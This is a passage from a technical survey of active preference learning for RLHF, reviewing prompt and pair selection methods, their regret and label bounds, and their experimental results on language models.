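In the first experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews from the IMDb dataset, and a sentiment classifier labelled the more positive completion in each pair as preferred. From a pool of 5,000 pairs, APO selected 250 (5%), and a reward model trained on these was more accurate on held-out pairs than one trained on 2,000 random pairs (40%). Das and colleagues then trained a policy using APO's reward model with 10% of the labels. It won 60% of comparisons with a policy trained using the best random reward model, which had 40% of the labels.

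These labels had no noise, because the completion with the higher classifier score always won. The task also depends on a single quality, sentiment, so the saving may not carry over to preferences that depend on many qualities and vary between people.

The second experiment used one-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, with Gemma-2b as the language model. Das and colleagues built a difficult training pool of 8,000 pairs by scoring the responses with a seven-billion-parameter reward model and sorting the pairs by reward difference. Pairs with a difference of at most 1 made up 56% of the pool, compared with about 43% of the source data. Pairs with a difference above 3 made up 12.5%, compared with about 19%.

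With 2,000 labels each, the policy based on APO beat the one based on random selection in 60% of comparisons, as judged by the same reward model. Das and colleagues chose this pool to show that careful selection matters, so the result is weaker evidence about an ordinary pool.

### Uncertainty about the best response

Mehta and colleagues choose prompts by how uncertain the learner is about the quality of the best response. They measure quality by the Borda score, which is a response's average win rate. Their algorithm, AE-Borda, estimates this score with a standard regression method that also provides confidence bounds.

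For each prompt, AE-Borda finds the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among the responses. It picks the prompt with the largest difference between the two and compares the response with the highest upper bound against a randomly chosen one. The final policy gives each prompt the response with the highest lower bound from any round.

The next table applies the rule to three prompts, each with two responses worth considering.

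| Prompt | Borda score of response A | Borda score of response B | Highest upper bound minus highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% to 70% | 10% to 50% | 10 points |
| 2 | 50% to 75% | 50% to 75% | 25 points |
| 3 | 50% to 90% | 20% to 40% | 40 points |

Unlike a rule based only on width, AE-Borda correctly ignores the large uncertainty about B in the first prompt, because B can't be the best response. But it would choose the third prompt, where A is certainly best and only its score is unknown. The second prompt is the only one that needs a label to show which response is better. AE-Borda guarantees a small loss once all the differences are small, but it can use labels on prompts where the loss is already zero.

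For linear functions, Mehta and colleagues' bound on the worst-prompt gap is of order $d/\sqrt T$, times a constant that converts Borda score differences into reward differences. Das and colleagues point out that this constant scales with $\kappa$, whereas their own bound scales with $\sqrt\kappa$. They also object to the proof's assumption that the reward and the Borda score belong to the same class of smooth functions. If the reward is linear in the features, the Borda score generally isn't, because it averages over logistic curves. Mehta and colleagues checked part of this assumption numerically and found that, for the random functions in their experiments, the Borda score was nearly always at least as smooth as the reward by their measure.

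Those experiments, which used ten random reward functions and 500 comparisons, also tested the choice of prompts separately from the choice of responses. AE-Borda had lower regret than a version that chose responses in the same way but drew prompts uniformly. Choosing prompts lowered the median loss across prompts as well as the maximum.

AE-Borda-DPO, the language-model version, draws opponents from the starting model because random text would make a useless opponent. It estimates uncertainty with dropout, scores a large batch of prompts and trains on the highest-scoring ones with DPO.

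Mehta and colleagues tested AE-Borda-DPO on four datasets with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged the final responses. AE-Borda-DPO generally beat uniform selection, especially later in training, but they describe the results as noisy and lacked the resources to run many random seeds. One dataset contains questions from the quiz show Jeopardy!, and its labels rank no answer above a wrong one. Models trained with AE-Borda-DPO learned to abstain more often when their answer would have been wrong, although models trained with either method rarely abstained.

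### Skipping labels that the learner can predict

Ji and colleagues' theoretical algorithm, APPO, takes prompts as they come and decides only whether to ask for a label. For each prompt, it draws a baseline response at random, then picks the response with the highest optimistic advantage over the baseline, which is the estimated reward difference plus the confidence radius times the width. If the width is below a threshold $\Gamma$, APPO shows the pair without asking for a label and leaves its estimates unchanged. Otherwise, it draws a new first response from its current policy, asks for a label, and updates its reward estimates and policy.

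The threshold $\Gamma$ depends on $\Delta$, the smallest non-zero loss that any response to any prompt can have. When APPO doesn't ask, the optimistic advantage of its chosen response exceeds the true advantage by at most $2\Gamma$ times the confidence radius. Ji and colleagues make $\Gamma$ small enough to keep this excess below $\Delta$. APPO chooses the response with the highest optimistic advantage, and the best response's optimistic advantage is at least as high as its true one, so the chosen response's loss is also less than $\Delta$. Since $\Delta$ is the smallest non-zero loss, the chosen response's loss must be zero.

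All the regret therefore comes from rounds in which APPO asks. The width exceeds $\Gamma$ in each of these rounds, and the elliptical potential lemma limits how often this can happen. The resulting bounds are

$$\text{Query}(T)\lesssim\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2},\qquad\text{Regret}(T)\lesssim\frac{d^2}{\Delta},$$

up to logarithms. Neither grows with the number of rounds. If APPO asked every time, its regret bound would instead be of order $d\sqrt T$.

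These orders leave out $\kappa$. The proof makes $\Gamma$ smaller in proportion to $1/\kappa$, so the bound on the number of labels grows with $\kappa^2$. APPO also requires the value of $\Delta$ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values when it is unknown, but each trial would use labels. For text, $\Delta$ is probably tiny, because two good responses can differ by a single word. With ten features, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is 400 when $\Delta=0.5$ but one million when $\Delta=0.01$. A developer who could accept a loss of 0.01 would gain little from the extra labels.

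Ji and colleagues report that AURORA, an algorithm Sekhari and colleagues proposed in 2023, has an additional factor of $A^3$ in its query bound compared with APPO. Here $A$ is the number of possible responses, so for 100 responses the factor is one million.

### ADPO and its pseudo-labels

ADPO adapts this method to language models. It processes existing response pairs in batches and requests a human label only when the difference between a pair's implicit DPO rewards is small. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. Like other margin-based rules, this one can't distinguish a known tie from an unresolved comparison. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of APPO doesn't carry over to ADPO.

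The paper's printed formula for this rule has the inequality reversed, which would send pairs with large differences to humans. The paper's text and results both support the version described here. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.8 increased the number of human labels from 16,000 to 43,000, but under the printed formula a higher threshold would tend to reduce that number.

Ji and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model on a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. They evaluated it on six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

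| Method | Human labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 40.36 | 27.90 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 41.41 | 30.17 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 41.88 | 29.72 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 41.39 to 41.79 | 28.73 to 29.26 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.41 | 20.39 | 58.12 |
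| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.52 | 28.51 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 43.20 | 29.26 | 58.80 |

ADPO's best average was 59.01 with 32,000 labels, compared with 58.66 for DPO with 62,000. Choosing which pairs to label does not explain this gain, because without pseudo-labels ADPO did slightly worse than DPO stopped early, which used fewer labels and did not select pairs. Ordinary DPO had also made 96% of its improvement by 35,700 labels, so on these tests a developer could save nearly half the labels by stopping sooner.

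The gain also depends on one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than full DPO on that test, but 0.3 points lower on average across the other five. With the lowest threshold, which produces the most pseudo-labels, ADPO scored well below the starting model on the mathematics test GSM8K.

Pseudo-labels also reduce the number of human labels ADPO requests, from 40,000 to 16,000 at a threshold of 1.0. Training on a pseudo-label widens the predicted difference that produced it, so the model becomes more confident and fewer pairs go to humans. This happens even when the prediction is wrong. SEA avoids the problem because its reward model never trains on its own labels.

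Pseudo-labels may also help because they come from pairs with large predicted differences. Melikidze and colleagues use two methods, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling and DeltaUCB, to select such pairs for training. Pseudo-labels let ADPO train the policy on pairs it would otherwise discard, with no extra labelling, provided the predictions are mostly right.

### Accounting for the estimated difference

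The usual criteria from experimental design depend only on widths. D-optimal design minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the fitted weights, and G-optimal design minimises the largest width of any comparison in the pool. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that both waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear. It proposes a rule that picks the pair with the most remaining uncertainty:

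$$\gamma\,w(z)-|z^\top\hat\theta|.$$

This is how much the plausible range of reward differences would have to shrink to exclude zero. In the blue sky example, it is 0.5 for A and B, −1 for A and C, and −0.5 for B and C. The rule therefore picks A and B, the only comparison that could change the answer.

The paper compares this rule with a G-optimal one on a problem with $d$ independent comparisons. The reward difference is 1 in all but one, where it is a small $\epsilon$. Both rules collect labels until it is clear which response is better in every pair. The G-optimal rule keeps all the widths equal and needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The new rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With $d=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the totals are 1,000 and 110 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

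However, this goal differs from minimising regret. Most of the 110 labels go to a comparison in which the wrong choice would add only 0.1 to the regret. The rule would also use labels to settle which of two poor responses is worse. The paper defends this by arguing that a reward model should be able to rank every response, and that the worst-prompt gap can be zero even when the model misranks responses below first place. These errors can matter when PPO trains on the reward model, because the policy also produces middling responses during training. They matter much less if the reward model only has to pick the best of several candidates.

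A second algorithm in the paper spreads labels over the pool to minimise the largest ratio of width to true reward difference. It first estimates the reward differences in a warm-up phase, then gradually drops pairs whose order is clear. The main term in its bound on the number of labels is close to a lower bound for any method. When reward differences are at most 4, that term is within a factor of about 7 of the lower bound, ignoring logarithms.

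However, the warm-up's formula requires more than a million labels with ten features and reward differences up to 4. The algorithm also has every selected comparison labelled again at the end, because the confidence bound in the proof doesn't hold when earlier answers influenced the choice of pairs. The simpler rule based on remaining uncertainty skips both steps.

In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) propose balancing varied features against moderate reward differences. Labelling a pair with estimated difference $\Delta$ and width $w$ multiplies the determinant of the design matrix $H$ by $1+\sigma'(\Delta)w^2$, so a useful pair has both a large width and a slope $\sigma'(\Delta)$ that isn't too small.

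| Type of pair | Estimated difference | Width | $\sigma'(\Delta)w^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical texts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Different texts of similar quality | 2 | 1 | 0.105 |
| Very different texts and quality | 6 | 1.5 | 0.0056 |

A tie between very different texts would be better still, but large differences in features usually come with some difference in reward.

### Selection rules for DPO

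Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, wanted rules that developers could add to DPO without changing the model or its training. The first scores a prompt by its predictive entropy, which is high when the language model spreads its probability over many responses:

$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log\pi(y^n\mid x),\qquad y^n\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x).$$

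Estimating the entropy requires only $N$ sampled responses and their probabilities. But high entropy doesn't always mean that the model needs more labels. A request for a poem has many good responses, so its entropy can stay high after any amount of training. The estimate also adds up log probabilities over all the words in a response, so prompts with long answers tend to score higher.

The second score measures the certainty of the preference between two responses predicted by DPO's implicit reward. *CoAct* (2026) uses both scores as baselines and also combines them. To choose $M$ pairs, the combined rule first keeps the $2M$ prompts with the highest entropy, then generates pairs for them and selects the $M$ pairs whose predicted preference is least certain. The second step has the same weakness as ADPO's margin.

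*ActiveDPO* (2025) replaces the fixed pool with one that changes in each iteration. The latest language model generates several new pairs for every prompt, the learner selects a batch for people to label, and DPO trains the model on the labels. The pool then reflects what the current model writes, but generating and scoring new pairs each time takes more computation. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) bases its selection criterion on the Sharpe ratio, which in finance divides an investment's average excess return by its volatility.

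A selection rule may help less when a strong model generates fresh responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares a two-stage rule based on Muldrew and colleagues' approach with random selection in online DPO, using the same labelling budget. Random selection is a strong baseline in this setting, where the current policy already supplies varied and relevant candidates.

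## Guarantees for nonlinear reward models and the gap to practice

The linear proof uses the number of features, $d$, to bound the widths and set the confidence radius. A neural reward model has no fixed list of features, so theorems about nonlinear rewards replace $d$ with other measures of how hard the reward is to learn. These theorems cover many more reward models, but they require either exact computations that are infeasible for a language model or networks far wider than anyone could build.

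### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension measures how many times a comparison can surprise a learner. Let $\Delta_r(z)$ be the reward difference that a reward model $r$ predicts for a comparison $z$. A comparison is $\epsilon$-independent of the earlier ones, $z_1,\dots,z_n$, if the class contains two reward models $r$ and $r'$ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^n\big(\Delta_r(z_s)-\Delta_{r'}(z_s)\big)^2}\le\epsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad|\Delta_r(z)-\Delta_{r'}(z)|>\epsilon.$$

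A new comparison is independent of the earlier ones if two reward models can nearly agree on all the earlier comparisons but disagree about the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every comparison is independent of all those before it, using one threshold of at least $\epsilon$ throughout.

Suppose every comparison is against the same opponent, whose reward is known to be 0.

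| Class of reward models | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|
| Linear in $d$ features | About $d$, up to a logarithm |
| A separate, unrelated reward for each of $N$ responses | $N$ |
| One unknown response out of $N$ has reward 1 and the rest have 0 | $N-1$ |

The last class contains only $N$ reward models, so with a million responses, 20 yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the right model. But comparing a response with the opponent tests only that response, so the learner may have to try nearly all the responses.

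Even a neural network with a single unit can behave like this. An example is a unit that outputs $\max(0,\,v^\top\phi-\tfrac12)$, where the weights $v$ and the features $\phi$ have length 1. With 768 features, there are more than $10^{20}$ vectors of length 1 whose pairwise inner products are all at most $\tfrac12$. A unit whose weights equal one of these vectors gives that vector a reward of $\tfrac12$ and all the others 0, so the eluder dimension is also more than $10^{20}$. This is a worst case, and a trained reward model may generalise far better, but that would not improve a guarantee that depends on the eluder dimension.

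To adapt the linear proof, we replace the width with the largest disagreement that past comparisons still allow:

$$U(z)=\max_{r,r'}\frac{|\Delta_r(z)-\Delta_{r'}(z)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_s\big(\Delta_r(z_s)-\Delta_{r'}(z_s)\big)^2}}.$$

For linear rewards this is essentially $w(z)$. A common variant of the eluder dimension, $d_E$, is the largest possible sum of $\min(1,U^2)$ over $T$ comparisons, so it takes the place of the elliptical potential lemma. The confidence radius now depends on $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of reward models in the class. The regret bound becomes

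$$\kappa\sqrt{d_E\,T\log M},$$

up to logarithms. For linear rewards, $d_E$ and $\log M$ are both about $d$, which gives the earlier bound of $\kappa d\sqrt T$. For an infinite class, $M$ counts groups of nearly identical models.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines a similar uncertainty and eluder dimension for models that predict a preference directly from both responses, so this kind of argument doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model.

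### Thompson sampling for general classes

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves a bound of this type. It treats a response as a sequence of $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In each round, the learner draws one model from its posterior distribution, finds the best policy under that model, and compares a response from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. Each policy is therefore used twice, first as the new policy and then as the previous one, so a bound on the new policies' losses also bounds the previous policies' losses.

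The proof doesn't need the Feel-Good term because it bounds Bayesian regret, which averages over true models drawn from the prior. Given the labels so far, the true model and the drawn model have the same distribution, so the value the drawn model predicts for its own best policy equals, on average, the true value of the best policy under the true model. The expected loss is therefore the average amount by which the drawn model overestimates the value of the learner's chosen policy, which the learner tests directly with its labels.

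The resulting regret bound is of order

$$H\kappa\sqrt{d_{BE}\,T\log\mathcal N},$$

where $\mathcal N$ counts groups of nearly identical functions. $d_{BE}$ is the Bellman eluder dimension, which applies the eluder definition to the errors a model makes when it predicts the value of one step from the next. With a single step, this error is just the error in the predicted reward.

The theorem also requires the class to contain every average of its models that the posterior could produce. Averages of linear functions are linear, so this requirement doesn't weaken the bound for linear rewards. For other classes, it can make the bound useless. There are $2^T$ possible sequences of $T$ labels, and each could produce a different average, so $\log\mathcal N$ could be as large as $T\log2$, and the bound would then grow in proportion to $T$. Feng and Fu acknowledge this problem for finite classes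 and leave open which other classes avoid it.

They also give $\kappa=2$ for the Bradley–Terry model, which can't be right because the logistic curve's slope never exceeds 1/4. When total rewards lie between 0 and $H$, the correct value is $2+e^H+e^{-H}$. This is 5.1 if the whole response is one step, about 22,000 for ten steps, and above $10^{43}$ if each of 100 tokens (the words or word fragments a language model produces) is a step.

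Every round starts from the same state, which for a language model means the same prompt. Drawing the prompt at random as a first step wouldn't remove this restriction, because the two responses would then usually answer different prompts.

### Coverability

The bound that Xie and colleagues prove for XPO limits the variety of the policies instead of the reward models. For a set of policies $\Pi$, the coverability is

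$$C=\min_\mu\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ can be any distribution over responses. For a single prompt, this equals the sum over responses of the highest probability that any policy in the set gives each one.

In the earlier XPO example, the reference policy gave responses A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1%, while an exploratory policy gave A and B 5% each and C 90%. The next table compares coverability with the largest ratio of any policy's probability of a response to the reference policy's.

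| Policies under consideration | Coverability | Largest ratio to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| The reference and exploratory policies | 1.89 | 90 |
| Every policy over A, B and C | 3 | 100 |

Older bounds for passive exploration depend on the quantity in the last column, so they get worse as the reference policy gives good responses less often. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls coverability "best-case coverage", because it needs only some distribution to cover the responses well. The two quantities can differ greatly. In a two-response problem constructed by Xie and colleagues, coverability is at most 2, but with $\beta=0.01$, online DPO without a bonus has a constant chance of keeping a KL-regularised gap of at least 1/8 for its first 134,000 rounds.

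The proof uses coverability in place of the widths. No policy can give a response $y$ a probability above $C\mu(y)$. Once the probabilities that past policies gave to $y$ add up to this amount, no new policy can give $y$ more than their total, so the learner has had enough chances to test that response. The probability that new policies give to responses that haven't yet reached this threshold adds up to at most $2C$ over the whole run.

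The number of labels in XPO's guarantee is proportional to $C\log|\Pi|$, and both factors can be enormous for language models. If every possible text had a policy in the set that always produced it, $C$ would equal the number of possible texts, which is about $10^{470}$ for 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. Xie and colleagues point out that $C$ can be much smaller when the policies resemble each other or are highly random. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion if every setting of the weights counts as a separate policy. The theorem helps explain why exploration might help when the reference policy rarely gives good responses, but developers can't use it to work out how many labels to buy.

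### Neural dueling bandits

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, analyse the reward network itself. Their learner picks the response with the highest estimated reward and pairs it with the one whose estimated reward plus confidence bonus is highest. A second version chooses the second response by Thompson sampling. The confidence widths use the gradient features described earlier, calculated before training.

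The proof relies on the network being very wide. The more units each layer has, the less the weights have to move to fit the same labels. The gradients then stay close to their starting values, so the reward is nearly a linear function of the change in the weights. The error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/6}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $m$ is the number of units per layer. Halving the error therefore takes about 64 times as many units per layer.

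The number of parameters would be useless as a value for $d$ because it grows with the width. In its place, Verma and colleagues use the effective dimension,

$$\tilde d=\log\det\Big(I+\frac{1}{\kappa\lambda}\sum_t\sum_{i<j}z_{t,ij}z_{t,ij}^\top\Big),$$

where $z_{t,ij}$ is the difference between the gradient features of candidates $i$ and $j$ in round $t$, divided by $\sqrt m$. It is small when these differences lie mostly along a few directions. The sum covers every pair of candidates, including those the learner never compares. The regret bound is of order

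$$\big(\kappa\sqrt{\tilde d}+B\sqrt{\kappa\lambda}\big)\sqrt{T\tilde d}.$$

The researchers assume that $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, which is necessary for the first term alone to grow more slowly than $T$. With 10,000 labels, the bound is useful only if $\tilde d$ is well below 100.

$B$ measures how complicated the true reward is relative to the network's initial gradients. A wide enough network can match any reward on a finite set of distinct inputs, so the theorem doesn't need a separate assumption that the network can represent the reward. But an irregular reward can make $B$ grow with the number of inputs, which makes the bound useless. The inputs also have to be clearly distinct, and this condition fails if the same prompt-response pair appears twice.

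One condition requires the number of units per layer, $m$, to grow faster than $T^{14}$, where $T$ is the number of labels. For 1,000 labels, that is more than $10^{42}$ units, ignoring the other factors. The experiments used 50 units per layer, with five features and five responses. They also recomputed the gradients as training changed the weights, and penalised the size of the weights instead of their distance from the starting point. The neural methods had lower regret than linear ones on rewards such as $10(x^\top\theta)^2$, which a linear model can't represent. For features and weights drawn as described, this reward averages about 5.6, while the theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1. The experiments show that the algorithm works on small nonlinear problems, but they don't test the theory's explanation of why it works.

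Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to a pool of prompts in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, picks the prompt with the widest pair, as APO does, then picks the two responses by the rule just described. They give a worst-prompt gap of order $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$, which they describe as smaller than APO's by a factor of about $\sqrt{\tilde d}$.

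The full bound also depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the feature differences, which that rate leaves out. If the differences have length at most 1 and $p$ components, this eigenvalue is at most $1/p$, so the omitted factor is at least $\sqrt p$. If there are more parameters than distinct pairs, the eigenvalue is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Scheid and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $d/\sqrt T$ for linear rewards, which shows that a factor of this kind can't be removed in general.

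In tests with synthetic rewards, 20 features and ten responses, the optimistic version of Neural-ADB had a smaller worst-prompt gap than APO and AE-Borda on two of three reward functions. Its average gap and regret were lower on all three. Verma and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

### What the learner has to compute

| Result | What replaces $d$ | What the theorem requires |
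|---|---|---|
| Feng and Fu | Bellman eluder dimension | An exact draw from the posterior and the best policy under that draw |
| Xie and colleagues | Coverability | The policy with the lowest value of a non-convex loss |
| Verma and colleagues | Effective dimension | A very wide network, trained until the gradient of its loss is zero |

In practice, people use ensembles instead of posterior draws, which Feng and Fu's remarks on approximate sampling would allow, but without a guarantee. XPO replaces the exact minimum with ordinary gradient training. Xie and colleagues still consider this an advance, because they regard earlier algorithms for general classes, including one Ye and colleagues proposed in 2024, as infeasible to implement faithfully. The neural dueling bandit has the weakest requirements for its optimiser, but it needs a confidence width based on the gradients of every parameter.

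All of these methods then have to find the best response among all possible texts, whereas practical systems search only a set of candidates. The regret argument still applies if regret is measured against the best candidate. But if that candidate's reward is 1 lower than that of the best possible text, collecting more labels on the same candidates won't reduce the difference.

### When training changes the features

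The elliptical potential lemma applies to past comparisons summed in fixed coordinates, but training the backbone changes those coordinates. Suppose the learner has labels for 100 pairs in which one response was longer, and the backbone represents both length and useful detail by a single feature. The width for a pair that differs in useful detail is then about 0.10. If the backbone later learns to represent length and detail separately, the old labels provide information only about length, and the correct width for detail is 1.

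If the features change during training, a learner that keeps the old matrix will underestimate its uncertainty. Rebuilding the matrix gives the right confidence widths, but the proof then no longer limits how often they can grow back. The theorem would have to limit how much the features change, which the neural dueling bandit does by requiring a network of nearly unlimited width.

Practitioners either freeze the backbone, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did, or train it and measure uncertainty with separate heads, as Asghari and colleagues did. The two systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of training the backbone. Freezing it keeps the widths consistent, but if two responses differ only by an arithmetic error that the embedding does not capture, their comparison has zero width and the learner will never select it.

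### A true reward outside the class

Random label noise partly cancels when the learner adds up many labels, but errors caused by an unsuitable model may all point the same way. Suppose the best linear model is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ on each response, and the learner fits numerical rewards by least squares. These errors can shift its estimate for a new feature vector $z$ by as much as

$$\varepsilon\sum_{s=1}^T|z^\top V^{-1}z_s|\le\varepsilon\sqrt T\,w(z).$$

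A typical width is about $\sqrt{d/T}$, so the shift can be about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ however many labels the learner collects.

This loss is unavoidable in the worst case. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) cites a lower bound on regret of order $d\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$. With $d=768$ features and an error of $\varepsilon=0.01$, the second term is about 0.28 per round, ignoring constants. The upper bound for general classes in *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) also includes a term for misspecification.

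Small errors in the reward model do less harm if wrong responses are clearly worse than the best one. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, assume that the reward of every wrong response is at least $\Delta$ below that of the best one. Like APPO, their algorithm learns only from inputs with large widths. If the model's error is below about $\Delta/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features, the algorithm has the same $d^2/\Delta$ regret bound as with an exact model. Above that level, no algorithm can learn efficiently in the worst case. For $\Delta=0.5$ and 768 features, the limit is about 0.018.

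These results apply to learners that see a numerical reward for a single action. Comparisons add the problem that the best-fitting reward model depends on which pairs the learner chooses. Saha and Krishnamurthy's negative result, covered earlier, applies to duels, but it uses their strict measure of regret, which compares the learner with a new rival each round.

In practice, developers reduce misspecification by using larger reward models and training more of their layers. Labelling a few random pairs whose confidence widths are already small would check for misspecification more directly, because these widths shrink even if the model is wrong.

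### Large rewards and batches of labels

If rewards had no upper limit, $\kappa$ would be infinite and the standard bounds would give no guarantee. Das and colleagues' theoretical algorithm therefore limits its weights to length at most $S$, while their practical version takes ordinary gradient steps on the log-loss without that limit. This difference probably matters less than the others, since regret in Di and colleagues' simulation fell as the rewards grew, even though $\kappa$ rose.

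Practical systems also choose many pairs before they receive any of the labels. Suppose the learner has never compared formality, $\lambda=1$, and it chooses 64 pairs that differ by one unit in formality. With the old matrix, every pair has a width of 1. If the learner updated the matrix after each pair, the width would fall to 0.125 by the last pair, and the squared widths would add up to 4.7 instead of 64.

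The same batch would do almost no harm after 10,000 comparisons of formality, because 64 more would change the width by only 0.3%. In general, if a batch no more than doubles the determinant of $V$, the old widths are too large by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$, and the proof still holds with a slightly worse constant. The learner can also update $V$ as it chooses each pair in the batch, since $V$ doesn't depend on the labels.

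In their dialogue experiment, Das and colleagues found that the reward model was more accurate with 20 batches than with 5 for the same number of labels. However, their algorithm trains the reward model after each batch, so the improvement may have come from extra training rather than from better-chosen pairs.

### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model can fail for a group of raters even if it holds exactly for each rater. Suppose one unit of formality adds 3 to the reward for half the raters and subtracts 1 for the other half.

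| Extra formality | First group prefers the formal response | Second group prefers it | All raters | Log odds for all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.45 |
| 2 units | 99.8% | 11.9% | 55.8% | 0.23 |

Under a linear reward, doubling the difference in formality would double the log odds to 0.90. Instead they fall by half, so no linear reward can fit both rows. Disagreement therefore causes misspecification that more labels can't remove. If different raters handle different kinds of prompt, the fitted reward also depends on which prompts the learner selects.

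Most developers pool the labels and train one reward model. An ensemble trained on pooled labels can't distinguish lasting differences in taste from random choices. If two equally large groups of annotators have opposite preferences about a pair of responses, every head will converge on a 50% chance that either response is preferred, and the learner will treat the pair as a known tie.

A model that predicts preferences directly, like the one in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, could fit both rows of the table, but it would still predict an average over raters rather than what any particular person wants. Treating the rater's group as part of the prompt would make the Bradley–Terry assumption hold again here. But if the two groups' tastes had nothing in common, the learner would have two separate problems and need about twice as many labels.

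### What a linear bound says about a reward head

The linear theorems apply most directly to a reward model with a frozen backbone and a single linear layer on top. Even then, a bound based on the number of features is of little use, because with $d = 4{,}096$ features, $d\sqrt T$ is below $T$ only after about 17 million labels.

The earlier bound based on the determinant of $V$ is smaller when the comparisons lie along only a few directions. Suppose the learner makes 10,000 comparisons, spread evenly over only 20 of the 4,096 directions, with $\lambda=1$. The average width is then at most 0.16. With 95% confidence and $\kappa$ at its minimum of 4, the radius is about 23, ignoring the effect of the penalty on large weights. The error in a typical reward difference is therefore guaranteed to be at most 3.6. An error that large could make two responses look evenly matched when the better one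 wins 97% of the time. With a million comparisons, the limit falls to about 0.6.

This is a worst-case bound, so the actual errors could be much smaller. But a developer can't use the theorem to certify that a response is best with the number of labels used in most of the experiments described so far. The widths can still be used to rank pairs by how well past labels cover them, which doesn't require the correct radius. A rule that drops responses once they are worse with high confidence does require it, and practical systems usually tune the radius or replace it with the spread of an ensemble.

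The heads in the 2024 and 2026 systems have two hidden layers, so the linear theorem wouldn't cover them even with a frozen backbone. The neural dueling bandit theorem is designed for such networks, but its proof requires them to be far wider than these heads.

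## Whether KL regularisation removes the need for exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses make a learner try responses that it would otherwise neglect, but they are hard to compute for a large model. Several theorems suggest that a learner optimising the KL-regularised objective may not need them. The KL penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference policy, so ordinary sampling may already produce the responses that matter. The penalty also makes small errors in the estimated reward cause less regret.

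### How far the best policy can move

At the best policy for a prompt, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the KL-regularised objective unchanged. This requires $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ to be the same for every response, which gives the formula behind DPO:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

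If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. $Z$ is an average of these values, so it lies in the same range. Therefore

$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the upper limit is about 2.7, so a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time has a probability of at most 2.7% under the best policy, however good the response is. The same limits apply to any policy that the learner computes from estimated rewards between 0 and 1. Without the KL penalty, the best policy might always give a response that the reference policy almost never produces.

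### Why small errors cost less

Let $\hat r$ be the fitted reward, $e=\hat r-r$ its error and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under $\hat r$. For $s$ between 0 and 1, let $\pi_s$ be the best policy for the reward $r+se$, so that $\pi_0=\pi^*$ and $\pi_1=\hat\pi$. Differentiating the loss of $\pi_s$ with respect to $s$ gives $\frac{s}{\beta}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(e)$, averaged over prompts. The total loss is therefore

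$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1 s\;\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(e)\big]\,ds.$$

The variance of the learner's reward errors is zero if the error is the same for every response to a prompt, so only errors in reward differences matter. Halving all the errors divides the variance by four.

Suppose a prompt has two responses and the learner misjudges their reward difference by $\delta$. The variance of the reward error is at most $\delta^2/4$, so the loss with a KL penalty is at most $\delta^2/(8\beta)$. Without the penalty, the learner might pick the wrong response and lose up to $\delta$. That limit also holds with the penalty, so the table shows the smaller of the two bounds.

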